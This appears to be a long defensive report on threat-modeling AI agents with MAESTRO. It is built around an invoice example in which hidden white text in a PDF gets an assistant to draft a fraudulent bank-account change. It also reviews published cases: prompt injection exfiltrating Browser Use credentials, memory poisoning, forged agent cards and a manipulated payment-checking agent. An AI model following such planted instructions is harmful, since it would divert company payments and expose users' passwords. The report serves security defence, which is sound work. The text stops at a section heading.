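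A team that follows the playbook first records the business context, including what the assistant is for, how much its failure would hurt the company, which regulations apply and how much risk the company will accept. Huang's first step covers only the agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. Without the business context, a team has trouble later judging how serious each threat is. The manufacturer's head of finance forbids payments to any bank account that nobody has checked with the supplier. Under that rule, a false account number is a serious failure, and an invoice filed under the wrong order is a minor one.

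The team then assigns the assistant's parts to MAESTRO's layers.

| Layer | Parts of the accounts-payable assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The rented language model |
| 2. Data operations | The invoice inbox; the search index of contracts, orders and emails |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The orchestrating code; the library that extracts text from PDF files; the function that drafts supplier changes |
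| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud server; the key with which the assistant logs in to the ERP system |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs of requests, drafts and acceptances |
| 6. Security and compliance | The assistant's ERP permissions; the rules on who may approve a change |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The ERP system's supplier records; the suppliers; the clerks |

A company with only one agent should still use all seven layers, according to Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*. The company can drop threats that need several agents, such as collusion or forged messages between them. Conflicts over shared data need more care, because one assistant may serve several clerks at once, including two who are changing the same supplier's record.

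The mapping shows that the assistant logs in to the ERP system with its own account, which has permission to change any supplier's record, instead of using the clerk's delegated permissions. A clerk who is only allowed to read those records could change one by asking the assistant.

The team also draws a data flow diagram and goes through every point where data crosses a trust boundary. At each crossing, it notes who checks the sender's identity and rights, who checks the content, and where the system relies on trust alone. The manufacturer finds two crossings without an adequate check. The text of an invoice reaches the model no matter who wrote it, and the ERP system saves any change the assistant's account sends.

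### Finding threats in each layer

In step 2, the team goes through the typical threats for each layer and keeps the ones that could affect this system. The playbook adds two preparations: a list of likely attackers and a study of where valuable data goes.

For a single agent, Agentic Threat Modeling suggests considering outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised services that supply the agent's data, and supply-chain attackers. It estimates 15 to 30 minutes for this, compared with one to two hours for a multi-agent system. For the manufacturer, a compromised data source deserves most of that time. A criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can send an invoice from the right address, for a genuine order and in the usual layout. A team that had considered only strangers might have relied on a filter for unknown senders, which would not stop this invoice.

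The team studies the flow of data by following each valuable item from creation to deletion. The most valuable item here is a supplier's bank account number. When the supplier signs up, the number enters the ERP system and an employee checks it. But suppliers print it on every invoice, so copies end up in the model's prompt, the search index and the logs. The company therefore has two sources for the same number, and nobody has decided which one counts if they differ.

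The hypothetical but plausible scenarios in Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* suggest further threats. One concerns an agent that handles expense claims, which is close to accounts payable, and everything that goes wrong in that scenario could also happen to the manufacturer. The agent applies an old policy because nobody has refreshed the search index. It goes straight from gathering data to approval because the workflow doesn't enforce the validation step in between. Somebody leaves the credentials for its ERP account in a code repository. An intruder deletes only selected log entries, so the record still looks intact.

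A threat record needs enough detail for someone to act on it. *Beyond the Mandate* describes each threat by the actor, the surface they work on, their capability and their goal. In the manufacturer's case, a fraudster who can email a PDF to the invoice inbox wants to redirect payments. An entry that reads only "prompt injection" leaves out all four details.

*Beyond the Mandate* also has a rule for threats that could belong to several layers. A threat goes in layer 1 only if it depends on how the model behaves. If a threat alters the descriptions of an agent's tools, its layer depends on which object the attacker changes. The invoice attack exploits how the model responds to text, so it belongs in layer 1, even though the text arrives in layer 2 and the harm occurs in layer 7.

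Without such a rule, even one team can assign the same threat to different layers. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors network traffic. Four of its ten threats (one of them renamed) have different main layers in the paper's mapping and its risk table. Memory manipulation, for example, belongs to the foundation model in the mapping and to the agent framework in the risk table.

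A team without time for ten phases can use Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quickstart*, which is meant to produce a basic threat model with 10 to 15 threats in half an hour. It recommends concentrating on layers 1, 3, 4 and 6. That is a poor choice for this assistant because the false invoice arrives in layer 2, and the clerk who accepts the change and the altered record are both in layer 7.

### From a supplier's invoice to a changed bank account

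In step 3, the team can trace a path through the data flow diagram from a place where an outsider can insert something to a place where the company could lose something. One such path at the manufacturer is as follows.

1. A fraudster who controls a timber supplier's mailbox emails an invoice for a genuine order. The PDF contains a note to the assistant in tiny white type. According to the note, the supplier has changed banks, the change already has approval, and the summary should call it a routine update (layer 7).
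2. The file arrives in the invoice inbox, and the extraction library copies out all its text, visible or not (layers 2 and 3).
3. The orchestrating code puts this text into the prompt together with the clerk's request to process the morning's invoices (layer 3).
4. The model follows the note and returns a call to the function that drafts supplier changes, with the fraudster's account number (layer 1).
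5. The orchestrating code confirms that the number has a valid format and prepares the draft (layer 3).
6. The clerk reads "routine update of supplier details" and clicks "accept" (layer 7).
7. The ERP system checks the permissions of the assistant's account, which may change any supplier's record, and saves the new number (layers 6 and 7).
8. The next payment run sends the money to the fraudster. The log shows only that the clerk accepted a change (layer 5).

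Every part except the model works as its owners intended. The clerk's approval is the easiest weakness to overlook. The clerk is judging a summary that the model wrote under the fraudster's influence, but a team that examined the layers one at a time could easily record the approval in layer 7 as a human check and not examine it further.

The playbook has seven patterns that help a team check for paths it has missed. The pattern closest to the path in this example starts with poisoned data, continues with an action by the agent and ends with damage spreading to other systems. The guide for single agents leaves this pattern out of its shorter list of four. It keeps the confused deputy, which fits the later part of the path, where the ERP system accepts a change because the assistant has the right to make it. A team with one agent would do better to go through all seven patterns, which takes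 little extra time.

### Scoring the threats

Huang's fourth step is to assess the likelihood and impact of each threat with a risk matrix, but he supplies neither the matrix nor a scale. Teams have to find one elsewhere. Zambare and colleagues multiply three ratings:

risk = likelihood × impact × exploitability

Likelihood is how probable the threat is, and impact is how serious the consequences would be. Exploitability is how easily an attacker could carry out the attack, given the system's exposure, the access required and the attack's complexity. Each rating is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and the score is the product of the three, so it ranges from 1 to 27.

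The manufacturer's team scores one threat from each layer.

| Layer | Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions in an invoice lead the assistant to draft a false change of bank account | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | Somebody plants a file which claims that a change of account already has approval | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | A crafted PDF file exploits a fault in the extraction library | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
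| 4 | Somebody finds the assistant's ERP key in a code repository and uses it | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | An insider deletes the log entries for one change | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | A clerk with read-only rights changes a record through the assistant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 7 | A clerk accepts a draft in which the model has misread a digit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

These ratings are judgements, and the method has no way to check them. The team rates the invoice attack as highly likely because criminals already send companies forged requests to change suppliers' bank details. It rates the impact as high because of the limit set by the head of finance. It rates exploitability as medium because anyone can email an invoice, but the hidden note has to work on an assistant that the fraudster can't test beforehand. Someone who thinks fraudsters can practise on similar assistants would rate exploitability 3, which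 would make the score 27.

The team can also rescore a threat with a control in place. Suppose the team adds a filter that removes hidden text from invoices and blocks any invoice that appears to contain instructions. If this lowers exploitability to 1, the invoice attack scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

Alternatively, the company could require confirmation outside the assistant. A second employee opens the change in the ERP system, sees the old and new account numbers directly from the database, and phones the supplier on the number already on file. The hidden note can then cause nothing worse than a rejected draft. If this lowers the impact to 1, the score is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6.

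On these figures confirmation is better than the filter, but small changes in the scores would alter that result. Had exploitability started at 3, either control would have reduced the score from 27 to 9. If the team expected busy employees to skip some of the phone calls and put the remaining impact at 2, confirmation would score 12 and the filter would look better. Confirmation also arguably reduces likelihood rather than impact, since a fraud that gets past it costs just as much. Lowering likelihood to 1 instead of impact also gives 6 here, but only because both started at 3.

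### What the score hides

Three ratings with three levels each allow 27 combinations, but their products take only ten values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 27. Very different threats can therefore have the same score. With the filter in place, the invoice attack scores 9 because it is likely and damaging but hard to exploit. The exposed ERP key also scores 9 because it is unlikely but damaging and easy to exploit. A likely, easy attack that does almost no harm would score 9 as well. These threats need different responses, so a team should always show the three ratings beside the product.

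The score does little to separate the ten threats that Zambare and colleagues rate. The threats have only four different scores: 9, 12, 18 and 27. Nine of the ten have the highest impact rating, so impact hardly affects the ranking. Zambare and colleagues treat a score of 9 as high priority when they illustrate the formula, yet it is the lowest score in their table of threats.

Multiplying the ratings is hard to justify. The ratings put threats in order, but a likelihood of 3 doesn't mean a threat is three times as probable as one rated 1. Likelihood and exploitability also overlap, because attackers prefer easy attacks, so the formula partly counts ease of attack twice.

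The scoring also underrates accidents. Nobody exploits a misread digit, for example, so the team has to enter a 1 for exploitability. An accident can therefore never score more than 9, however common and damaging it is. This is a serious flaw when an assistant can do harm without any attacker.

In Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a team rates severity from low to critical and likelihood from unlikely to very likely, then looks up the risk level in a table instead of multiplying the two ratings. A high-severity threat is a medium risk if it is unlikely and a critical risk if it is likely. The team uses the attacker's route and the complexity of the attack only to break ties. The invoice attack would be a critical risk, and the company would have to delay the assistant's release until it had dealt with the threat.

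This approach doesn't treat ratings as quantities and is probably the better choice for most teams. It still groups sixteen combinations into four levels, so ties are common. It doesn't suit accidents well either, because the guide defines likelihood largely by how skilled an attacker must be.

### CVSS, the standard severity score

Many security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, maintains CVSS and specifies the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

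An analyst first rates the flaw on eleven base metrics. Five describe the attack:

- whether the attacker can work over a network or must be closer
- whether the attacker has to get around built-in defences
- whether success depends on particular conditions in the system
- what privileges the attacker needs
- whether a user has to take part

The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in others connected to it. The company that uses the software can then add threat metrics, which record whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which account for its own controls and priorities.

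CVSS relies on expert comparisons instead of multiplying these ratings. Its designers grouped about 15 million possible combinations into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare examples from the sets, and based the scores on the resulting order. The scores still depend on opinion, but everyone uses the same opinions, so two analysts who choose the same metrics get the same score. Each score comes with a vector string, a short code that lists the chosen metrics, so others can see exactly where they disagree.

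In CVSS terms, the fraudster in the invoice attack works over a network and needs no privileges in the ERP system. The clerk has to accept the draft, which CVSS classes as active interaction, even though the clerk doesn't know about the attack. The main loss is of integrity, because the fraudster changes a record. The manufacturer's own filter belongs under the environmental metrics, since other users of the same software may not have it. An attack that works only on some attempts is harder to rate. CVSS has a metric for attacks that depend on conditions in the system, but one of FIRST's examples is a race between two processes, and a model that picks its words partly at random doesn't fit that metric well.

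CVSS also does not measure risk, as the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics*. The database publishes only base scores, and if a vendor reveals no details about a flaw, NVD analysts assume the worst and give it a 10. The trade publication MSSP Alert complains that CVSS scores lack context, citing the security firm VulnCheck's finding that only 1% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had confirmed exploitation. That criticism is fair for base scores, but CVSS 4.0 lets a company lower the score if nobody has reported an attack, though the company has to collect that information itself.

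For a threat model, the bigger limitation is that CVSS rates only flaws in software. These clearly include a fault in the PDF library, but not a clerk who accepts every draft or an account the company has given too many permissions, though both help the fraudster. CVSS is therefore most useful for the conventional parts of an assistant. A newer OWASP project, AIVSS, adapts it to AI agents.

### Planning controls and recording what remains

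For step 5, Huang distinguishes controls for a single layer, controls that span layers (such as system-wide monitoring), and controls specific to AI. Some AI-specific controls, such as training a model to resist adversarial examples, are of little use to a company that rents its model.

The playbook classifies controls by what they do. Preventive controls stop an attack, detective controls reveal it, corrective controls help the company recover, and deterrent controls discourage attackers. Agentic Threat Modeling recommends at least one preventive and one detective control for every high or critical threat. Against the invoice attack, the manufacturer chooses confirmation by a second employee and the filter as preventive controls, and a daily report of changed bank accounts as the detective control. As a corrective control, it holds the first payment to any new account for three days to give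 the supplier time to object.

The case studies add the condition that preventive controls must not depend on the model's compliance. The manufacturer could tell the assistant in its standing instructions never to accept bank details from an invoice. That might help, but the fraudster's note would be in the same prompt, and the assistant might follow it instead. The second employee's approval works only if the ERP system itself enforces it.

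A team that follows the playbook checks this in the code validation phase, which has no counterpart in Huang's six steps. The team looks for the code or setting that implements each planned control, and for tests of it. Suppose the manufacturer's programmers find that the ERP system requires a second approval for changes made on its own screens, but not for changes made through its programming interface. The fraud would still succeed because the assistant uses that interface, even though the company's manual would describe the control correctly.

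If the manufacturer had bought the assistant from a vendor, it might have no code to check. In that case, Agentic Threat Modeling advises teams to skip the phase, record that nobody has verified the controls, and treat them as only planned unless the vendor provides an attestation or an outside audit. This is a sensible default, although an attestation may be worth little more than a promise like the one Fireworks had made to Notion to keep no customer data.

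Finally, the team records the residual risk. With the filter and the confirmation both in place, the invoice attack scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, but it could still succeed if the second employee phones the number printed on the invoice instead of the one on file. The playbook requires a named owner for each risk that the company accepts or postpones, preferably somebody from the business as well as the technical staff. Here the owner would be the head of finance, whose limit the attack would break. The playbook also requires scheduled reviews of these risks, monthly for critical ones, quarterly for high ones, twice a year for medium ones and once a year for low ones.

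To decide which controls to work on first, the playbook uses another formula:

effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

Risk levels run from 1 for low to 4 for critical. Implementation status is 0 for a control that doesn't exist, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. A critical risk with a partial control therefore has an effective risk of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A complete control reduces it to zero.

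For prompt injection, a result of zero would be dangerous because a fully installed filter can still miss some attacks. The guide warns that some risk can remain even at zero. It also counts a control as partial if it covers only part of the threat, so a filter against injected instructions should never count as complete.

The playbook is inconsistent about deadlines. Its scoring guide requires action on critical risks before the next release or within 24 hours, while its process document allows up to 30 days for critical threats with no control in place. The shorter deadline is right for an assistant that can redirect payments.

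### Monitoring the assistant and reopening the model

In step 6 the team puts the controls in place, monitors the assistant and updates the threat model as the system changes. The manufacturer's team closes the gap in the programming interface and gives the assistant the clerk's delegated permissions instead of its own broad account. Every month the team sends a set of test invoices with planted instructions, repeating each one many times, and records how often the assistant drafts a false change.

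The threat model goes out of date if nobody revisits it when the assistant changes. In an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, Steven Leath and Ken Huang describe this drift as the main problem, based on their experience with the scanning tool to which they added MAESTRO's layers. Typical causes are a new tool, an edited system prompt, a third-party plugin or a new memory store. The scanner can run whenever a developer proposes a code change and report only the threats that the change introduces, so developers don't have to read the same list every time. But it examines code and covers mainly the first three layers, so it can miss changes elsewhere.

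The team should revisit the threat model whenever it adds a connector. If the manufacturer links the assistant to an online portal where suppliers upload documents, outsiders gain another way to send text to the assistant, one that the invoice filter doesn't cover. Agentic Threat Modeling advises restarting from the architecture phase, in which the team maps the new part to a layer, and then continuing through the later phases.

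A change of model is easier to miss. The playbook's triggers for an update include new agents, tools and integrations, new regulations, and incidents or near misses, with a review at least every quarter, but they don't include a new version of the model. A new version leaves the diagram unchanged, but the test results and exploitability rating still describe the old one. The manufacturer should repeat its tests before switching. If the vendor updates the model without notice, only the monthly tests will show the difference.

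Wider permissions aren't on the playbook's list either, and a manager can often grant them by changing a single setting. Six months after the launch, the manufacturer's accounts-payable department might ask to drop the second approval for small suppliers because the phone calls take too long. A fraudster could then avoid that approval by choosing a small supplier. The impact rating for those suppliers would go back up from 1 to 3, tripling the risk score without any change to the code.

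## Case reports: what teams found when they applied the layers

Several teams have published the threat models they made with MAESTRO's seven layers. These reports show that people can apply the method and that it gives them a list of threats they could work from. They can't show that the layers find more threats than another method would, because no team also analysed its system in a different way. They also can't show that the method prevents attacks, because no team tested its system by attacking it before and after the fixes.

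### The closest cases to enterprise software

Nobody appears to have published a MAESTRO analysis of a deployed assistant in office, customer-management, service-desk or resource-planning software. Companies may have done such analyses and kept them private, since a list of a product's weaknesses would help attackers. The closest published examples are hypothetical or don't name the system.

The playbook derived from OWASP's guide includes a *Worked Example* about an invented customer-support assistant. The assistant uses a rented model, searches product manuals and past support tickets, and creates or updates records in a customer relationship management (CRM) system such as Salesforce. Employees review answers the software flags as doubtful. The analysis lists 18 threats, with two or three for each layer and three that cross layers.

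Some of these threats would be easy to miss in a search limited to attacks on the model. If a customer asks the company to delete their data, employees may remove it from the CRM while passages from the customer's old tickets stay in the search index and appear in somebody else's answer. In one cross-layer threat, an attacker plants a document that contains harmful technical advice and instructions to the model. The instructions suppress the flag that would have sent the answer to a human reviewer.

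The example also contains duplicates. Layer 3 has an entry for misuse of the CRM connector, layer 7 has one for abuse of the CRM integration, and a cross-layer entry describes prompt injection that leads to theft of CRM data. In all three, an attacker gets the assistant to fetch other customers' records. Limiting the connector to the records of the customer in the conversation could deal with most of this.

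The case studies in Agentic Threat Modeling include a hypothetical expense-claims agent that works with an ERP system. According to the playbook, the most dangerous pattern for this agent can occur without an attacker. The model invents an expense rule, the search finds a policy passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim. An employee can also exploit the search deliberately by wording a claim to resemble a permitted category.

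Steven Leath and Ken Huang's article for the Cloud Security Alliance comes closer to a real system because it analyses code. They ran their scanner on an assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, the scanner identified 24 assets and 169 data flows and reported nine threats.

The most serious finding was a path through the whole assistant, in which user messages reached the model unchecked and the model's output reached the tools without a permissions check. The assistant also stored conversations in long-term memory, so an injected instruction could influence later sessions. Leath and Huang compare a successful injection to giving the attacker a login on the server.

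However, they didn't try the attack, and they describe the assistant only as "representative", without naming it. They also report that, across dozens of scans, every agent with access to tools had critical findings. Even if that's accurate, a rating shared by all these agents doesn't help a company decide which one to fix first. For one moderately complex agent, the scanner recommended 204 mitigations. More practical than the full list is their finding that encryption and better handling of passwords and keys addressed nearly half of the threats in their example.

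### A network-monitoring agent

The most complete case is the August 2025 study by Zambare and colleagues at Texas Tech University. They built a prototype agent that records network traffic, measures delays and looks for signs of attack. A language model explains anomalies and suggests responses, and a dashboard shows the results to an administrator. The agent also keeps a file of past attacks, which a tuning module uses to decide how long to record traffic after an anomaly.

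Like an embedded assistant, the agent has a model surrounded by ordinary software, a memory and logs, although it doesn't search company documents or act on business records.

Zambare and colleagues assigned the agent's parts to the seven layers and listed ten threats. They matched each threat to a main layer, noted which other layers it might affect, and scored it with the formula used for the invoice attack.

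| Threat | Main layer in the mapping | Main layer in the risk table | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Manipulation of the model's step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Exploitation of planning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Exploitation of links between agents | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Manipulation of instructions | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
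| Manipulation of memory and context | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful use of critical systems | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Supply chain compromise | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Zambare and colleagues don't explain the four differences between the mapping and the risk table. The mapping spreads the threats over six layers, with at most two in each. The risk table puts five in layer 3 and none in layers 5, 6 or 7. A manager dividing up the work would give supply chain attacks to the compliance team under the mapping, but to the data team under the risk table.

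The paper's first summary of the threats adds to the confusion, because its column for MAESTRO layers lists terms such as "perception", "reasoning" and "memory", which aren't the names of MAESTRO layers. The confusion doesn't affect the scores, because the formula doesn't use layers, but it weakens one of the study's main arguments for MAESTRO, that it lets a team locate threats precisely.

#### The overload test

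Zambare and colleagues tested two of the threats on their prototype. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from GoldenEye, a program that floods web servers with requests. They sent it at 10,000 packets per second and repeated the recording five times. Processor and memory load rose sharply, and the dashboard fell behind.

The paper is inconsistent about how much the attack delayed the dashboard. In one passage, the normal interval between updates is 7 to 8 seconds and the attack increases it about 13 times, which would mean 91 to 104 seconds. In another, the interval roughly doubles, from 5 or 6 seconds to 13 seconds. Updates in a console log in the paper are about 12 seconds apart, so "13 times" is probably a mistake for "13 seconds". An administrator can work with a dashboard that is 13 seconds late, but a short attack might be over before it appeared on one that is 100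 seconds late.

Either figure supports the conclusion that the prototype lacked adequate protection against heavy traffic. Zambare and colleagues acknowledge that later versions need limits on the rate of incoming data or a better way to share out computing power. They ran the test on a single machine, so it doesn't show how a larger installation would perform.

#### The memory test

For the second test, they added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. With genuine records or an empty file, the tuning module set a reasonable recording time, such as 34 seconds. With the false records, it assessed the network as under serious threat and recorded for much longer after each anomaly. The resulting files were so large that they slowed the detection software and used a lot of memory and processing power. The false records caused this resource exhaustion without any change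 to the program itself.

Zambare and colleagues describe this as a low-effort, high-impact attack. Yet they classify the test as knowledge base poisoning, which has the lowest exploitability rating in their table and is tied for the lowest score. Raising exploitability from 1 to 3 would triple the score to 27, the same as resource exhaustion.

The low rating may still be right, because the researchers edited the file by hand, whereas an attacker would first have to find a way to write to it. The test shows how much damage an attacker could do with that access, but not how hard it is to get. For an enterprise assistant, that difficulty would depend on whether text from an email or a shared document can enter the assistant's memory without anyone's approval.

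The classification is doubtful too. The paper's own example of memory manipulation is an attacker who alters the agent's alert history, which is almost exactly what the researchers did. The threat would have scored 12 if it had been classified as memory manipulation.

The paper recommends defences for every layer, including isolating the memory, checking the agent's plans before it carries them out, and restoring an earlier state after an attack. Zambare and colleagues didn't repeat either test with these defences in place, so the study confirms two weaknesses in their own prototype but provides no evidence that the recommended controls would fix them.

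### Whether STRIDE would have found the same weaknesses

A method without layers, such as STRIDE, would almost certainly have found both weaknesses. STRIDE has categories that cover overloading the agent (denial of service) and altering its history file (tampering).

Analysts already apply STRIDE to the parts of AI systems. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies it to five components of systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to tools and data. These components include the language model and external data stores. An analyst using the same approach on the monitoring agent would treat the history file as a data store and ask who could tamper with it, then treat the traffic recorder as a process and ask who could overload it.

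Zambare and colleagues argue that analysts can't use STRIDE to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. The link between the false history and the overloaded machine looks like good evidence for this, because an analyst who checked one component at a time might list tampering and denial of service separately and miss the connection.

But their own layered analysis didn't predict the link either. Both of their tables list effects of knowledge base poisoning on layers 1 and 3, but not on layer 4, where they place resource exhaustion. They found the connection only when they ran the test. A data flow diagram could have suggested it in advance, with arrows from the history file to the tuning module and on to the traffic recorder.

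### A browsing agent with two confirmed flaws

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, analysed Browser Use, a popular open-source agent that operates a web browser for its user. It reads pages, clicks links, fills in forms and can log in to websites. It resembles an enterprise assistant more closely than the network monitor does, because it reads text written by strangers and acts with its user's credentials.

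One team assigned the usual parts of a browsing agent to the seven layers, listed 32 threats, three to six per layer, and rated the severity of each. One critical threat in layer 5 would concern any company that records what its assistant does. In this case, the agent enters a customer's card number on a bank's website, the monitoring system saves a screenshot, and every engineer with access to the dashboard can see the number.

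Mudryi and colleagues consider prompt injection the most widespread threat. In their account, it moves through the layers much as the false invoice does, but it may also falsify the logs in layer 5 and expose the passwords that layer 6 should protect.

They also reviewed Browser Use's code and found two serious flaws. One was in how the code checked addresses against the list of websites the agent is allowed to visit. A web address can include a username and password before the site's name, separated by a colon. The code removed everything after the first colon and treated the rest as the site's name. An attacker could therefore put an approved site's name in the username field, and the agent would accept the address but open a different site, such as a service on the company's internal network.

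Mudryi and colleagues rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-47241, and the developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

The other flaw, which they rated 8.8, involved passwords. Browser Use hides passwords from the model by giving it placeholders, and inserts the real values when it carries out the model's commands. Mudryi and colleagues planted instructions on a GitHub page and asked the agent to read it. The instructions told the model to visit another website and submit every placeholder in its prompt. If the model obeys, Browser Use replaces the placeholders with the real username and password, so the protection doesn't work against someone who can control the model. Mudryi and colleagues demonstrate the attack working with GPT-4o but don't report how often it succeeded.

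The layers helped with one of these flaws more than the other. Prompt injection is the first threat on the layer 1 list and is rated critical, so a team using that list would have known to test for it. The discovery of the faulty website check is harder to credit to MAESTRO. Mudryi and colleagues found that flaw by reading the code. They had placed lists of allowed sites in layer 6, but the three threats they named for that layer were theft from the password store, evasion of rate limits and evasion of content filters.

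A team with only the threat model might well have recorded the list of allowed sites as a working control. This is good evidence that the playbook's code validation phase is useful. A company that buys a closed product can't read the code, but it can test such addresses against the product's restrictions.

### Two analyses of the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent is a protocol from Google that lets AI agents from different suppliers find one another and exchange tasks. An office assistant could use it to ask a travel company's agent to book a trip. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its abilities and how to connect to it.

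Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, used MAESTRO to identify ten threats to systems built on the protocol. An attacker can publish a forged agent card so that other agents send confidential tasks to the wrong server. An attacker who intercepts a valid request can resend it to make the agent repeat the task. Agent cards are also untrusted text for an enterprise assistant, because an attacker can hide instructions in them. The assistant's model may follow those instructions when it reads a card to decide whether the other agent is suitable.

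On April 30, 2025, two of the same authors published a separate article, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025), which lists 14 threats and gives two examples of cross-layer attacks. Its list overlaps with the paper's, but only the paper includes compromised software components and instructions hidden in cards. Only the article includes theft of the model through repeated queries and attacks that force agents to use an older, less secure version of the protocol.

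The two analyses also assign similar threats to different layers. A server that impersonates a trusted one is a layer 4 threat in the paper and a layer 3 threat in the article. Interference with logs is mainly a layer 6 problem in the paper and a layer 5 problem in the article. Neither list is presented as complete, and the two may have been written for different readers. Still, Huang created MAESTRO and co-wrote both analyses. If his results vary this much for the same protocol, a company shouldn't expect two of its teams to produce matching threat models.

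Habler and colleagues also apply the layers to two hypothetical systems. In one, agents from several vendors use a company's server to edit, summarise and review documents, which is close to what an office assistant does. The team names at least one threat in each layer, including instructions hidden in messages, leaks of confidential data, and floods of tasks that overload the server. They rate both likelihood and impact as high for the system as a whole but don't rate the individual threats, so the company can't tell from the analysis where to start. Neither publication reports any attacks, and Huang and Habler leave testing as a next step.

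Other analyses apply the layers to MCP, which matters more for most assistants because it connects them to tools and data. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) uses the layers to organise threats to each component of the protocol. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) examines agents that write and run a program to use their tools, instead of requesting one tool at a time. This code can do things that a fixed list of functions wouldn't allow, and the paper finds a larger attack surface in all seven layers. A company whose supplier switches to code execution should review its threat model, even if the assistant looks the same to users.

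### AAGATE: the layers as a design for a product

In *AAGATE* (October 2025), Huang, Lambros and colleagues use MAESTRO to design a platform on which companies can run and supervise AI agents. They assign the platform's components to the seven layers, from a locally hosted language model in layer 1 to a register of approved agents in layer 7. They then match threats in each layer to the platform's protections.

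The most useful part for an enterprise assistant is a single gateway for every action that affects the outside world. To change a database or contact another service, an agent must send a request to the gateway, which checks it against the company's rules, carries it out if they allow it, and records the result. A company could route all of an assistant's connectors through such a gateway and enforce limits on them without relying on the model to comply. The gateway would also be an attractive target, since anyone who controlled it could act through every connector.

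The platform has a second agent that reviews the plans of high-risk agents before they act. If the reviewer raises a critical alert, another component cuts off the suspect agent's network access. The paper calls this a "millisecond kill-switch" but gives no measurements of its speed or of how often the reviewer is wrong. Frequent false alarms would be a serious problem for an assistant that employees use all day.

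AAGATE is weak evidence for MAESTRO as a way to find threats. The authors analysed their own design and matched the threats to protections it already had, so it isn't surprising that they found a protection for every layer. They released an open-source prototype, and the paper includes screenshots of it, but they report no attacks on it.

Even here, the paper doesn't apply the layers consistently. It lists the gateway under layer 7 as a component but under layer 3 as a protection. It also treats tool misuse as a layer 3 threat, although Huang's original framework put it in layer 7.

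Huang is the corresponding author of the AAGATE paper and co-wrote both Agent2Agent analyses and the article about the code scanner. None of these four publications tests an attack. The two studies that do, on the network monitor and the browsing agent, come from teams that don't include him.

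## Comparison tests: do layered models find threats that other methods miss?

A fair test would give two methods the same system, information and amount of time, and count the real threats each finds. No published test of MAESTRO appears to meet all these conditions. *Beyond the Mandate*, the August 2026 study of a payments protocol, comes closest. It compares a catalogue of threats built with MAESTRO against the output of an automated STRIDE tool. Another 2026 test has a better benchmark, applications with known flaws, but doesn't include a layered method.

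### A catalogue of 48 threats

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets AI agents buy things for people. Its main safeguard is a pair of digitally signed records called mandates. One proves to the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and the other proves to payment companies that the user authorised the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also lets users sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and leave the agent to buy on its own.

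The signatures protect a mandate from changes after signing, but not the product listings, messages and tool results that the agent uses to prepare it. The clerk's approval in the accounts-payable example has much the same weakness.

The research team, from Ben-Gurion University and the financial software company Intuit, divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes. They also defined five ways to deploy the protocol. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant's agent. The others add a separate tool server for each side, several cooperating agents on each side, a marketplace that acts for many sellers, or a tool server that both sides share. The team counted a deployment as a new type only if it exposed at least one threat that the earlier types did not.

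The team combined these with lists of attackers and access rights to produce a catalogue of 48 threats. Eight were high-risk in at least one deployment. No complete public deployment of the protocol existed, so the team built a test system and demonstrated attacks that cover all eight high-risk threats.

In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. One of the shopping agents is supposed to compare the mandate with the request, but somebody has changed its prompt so that it accepts deviations that seem justified. A dishonest merchant claims in its listing that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and its tool returns a price range of $50 to $80. The checking agent doesn't object, the user approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera with every signature valid. The team's fix is to have ordinary software, outside the model, reject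 any limit higher than the user's.

### What the layers contributed

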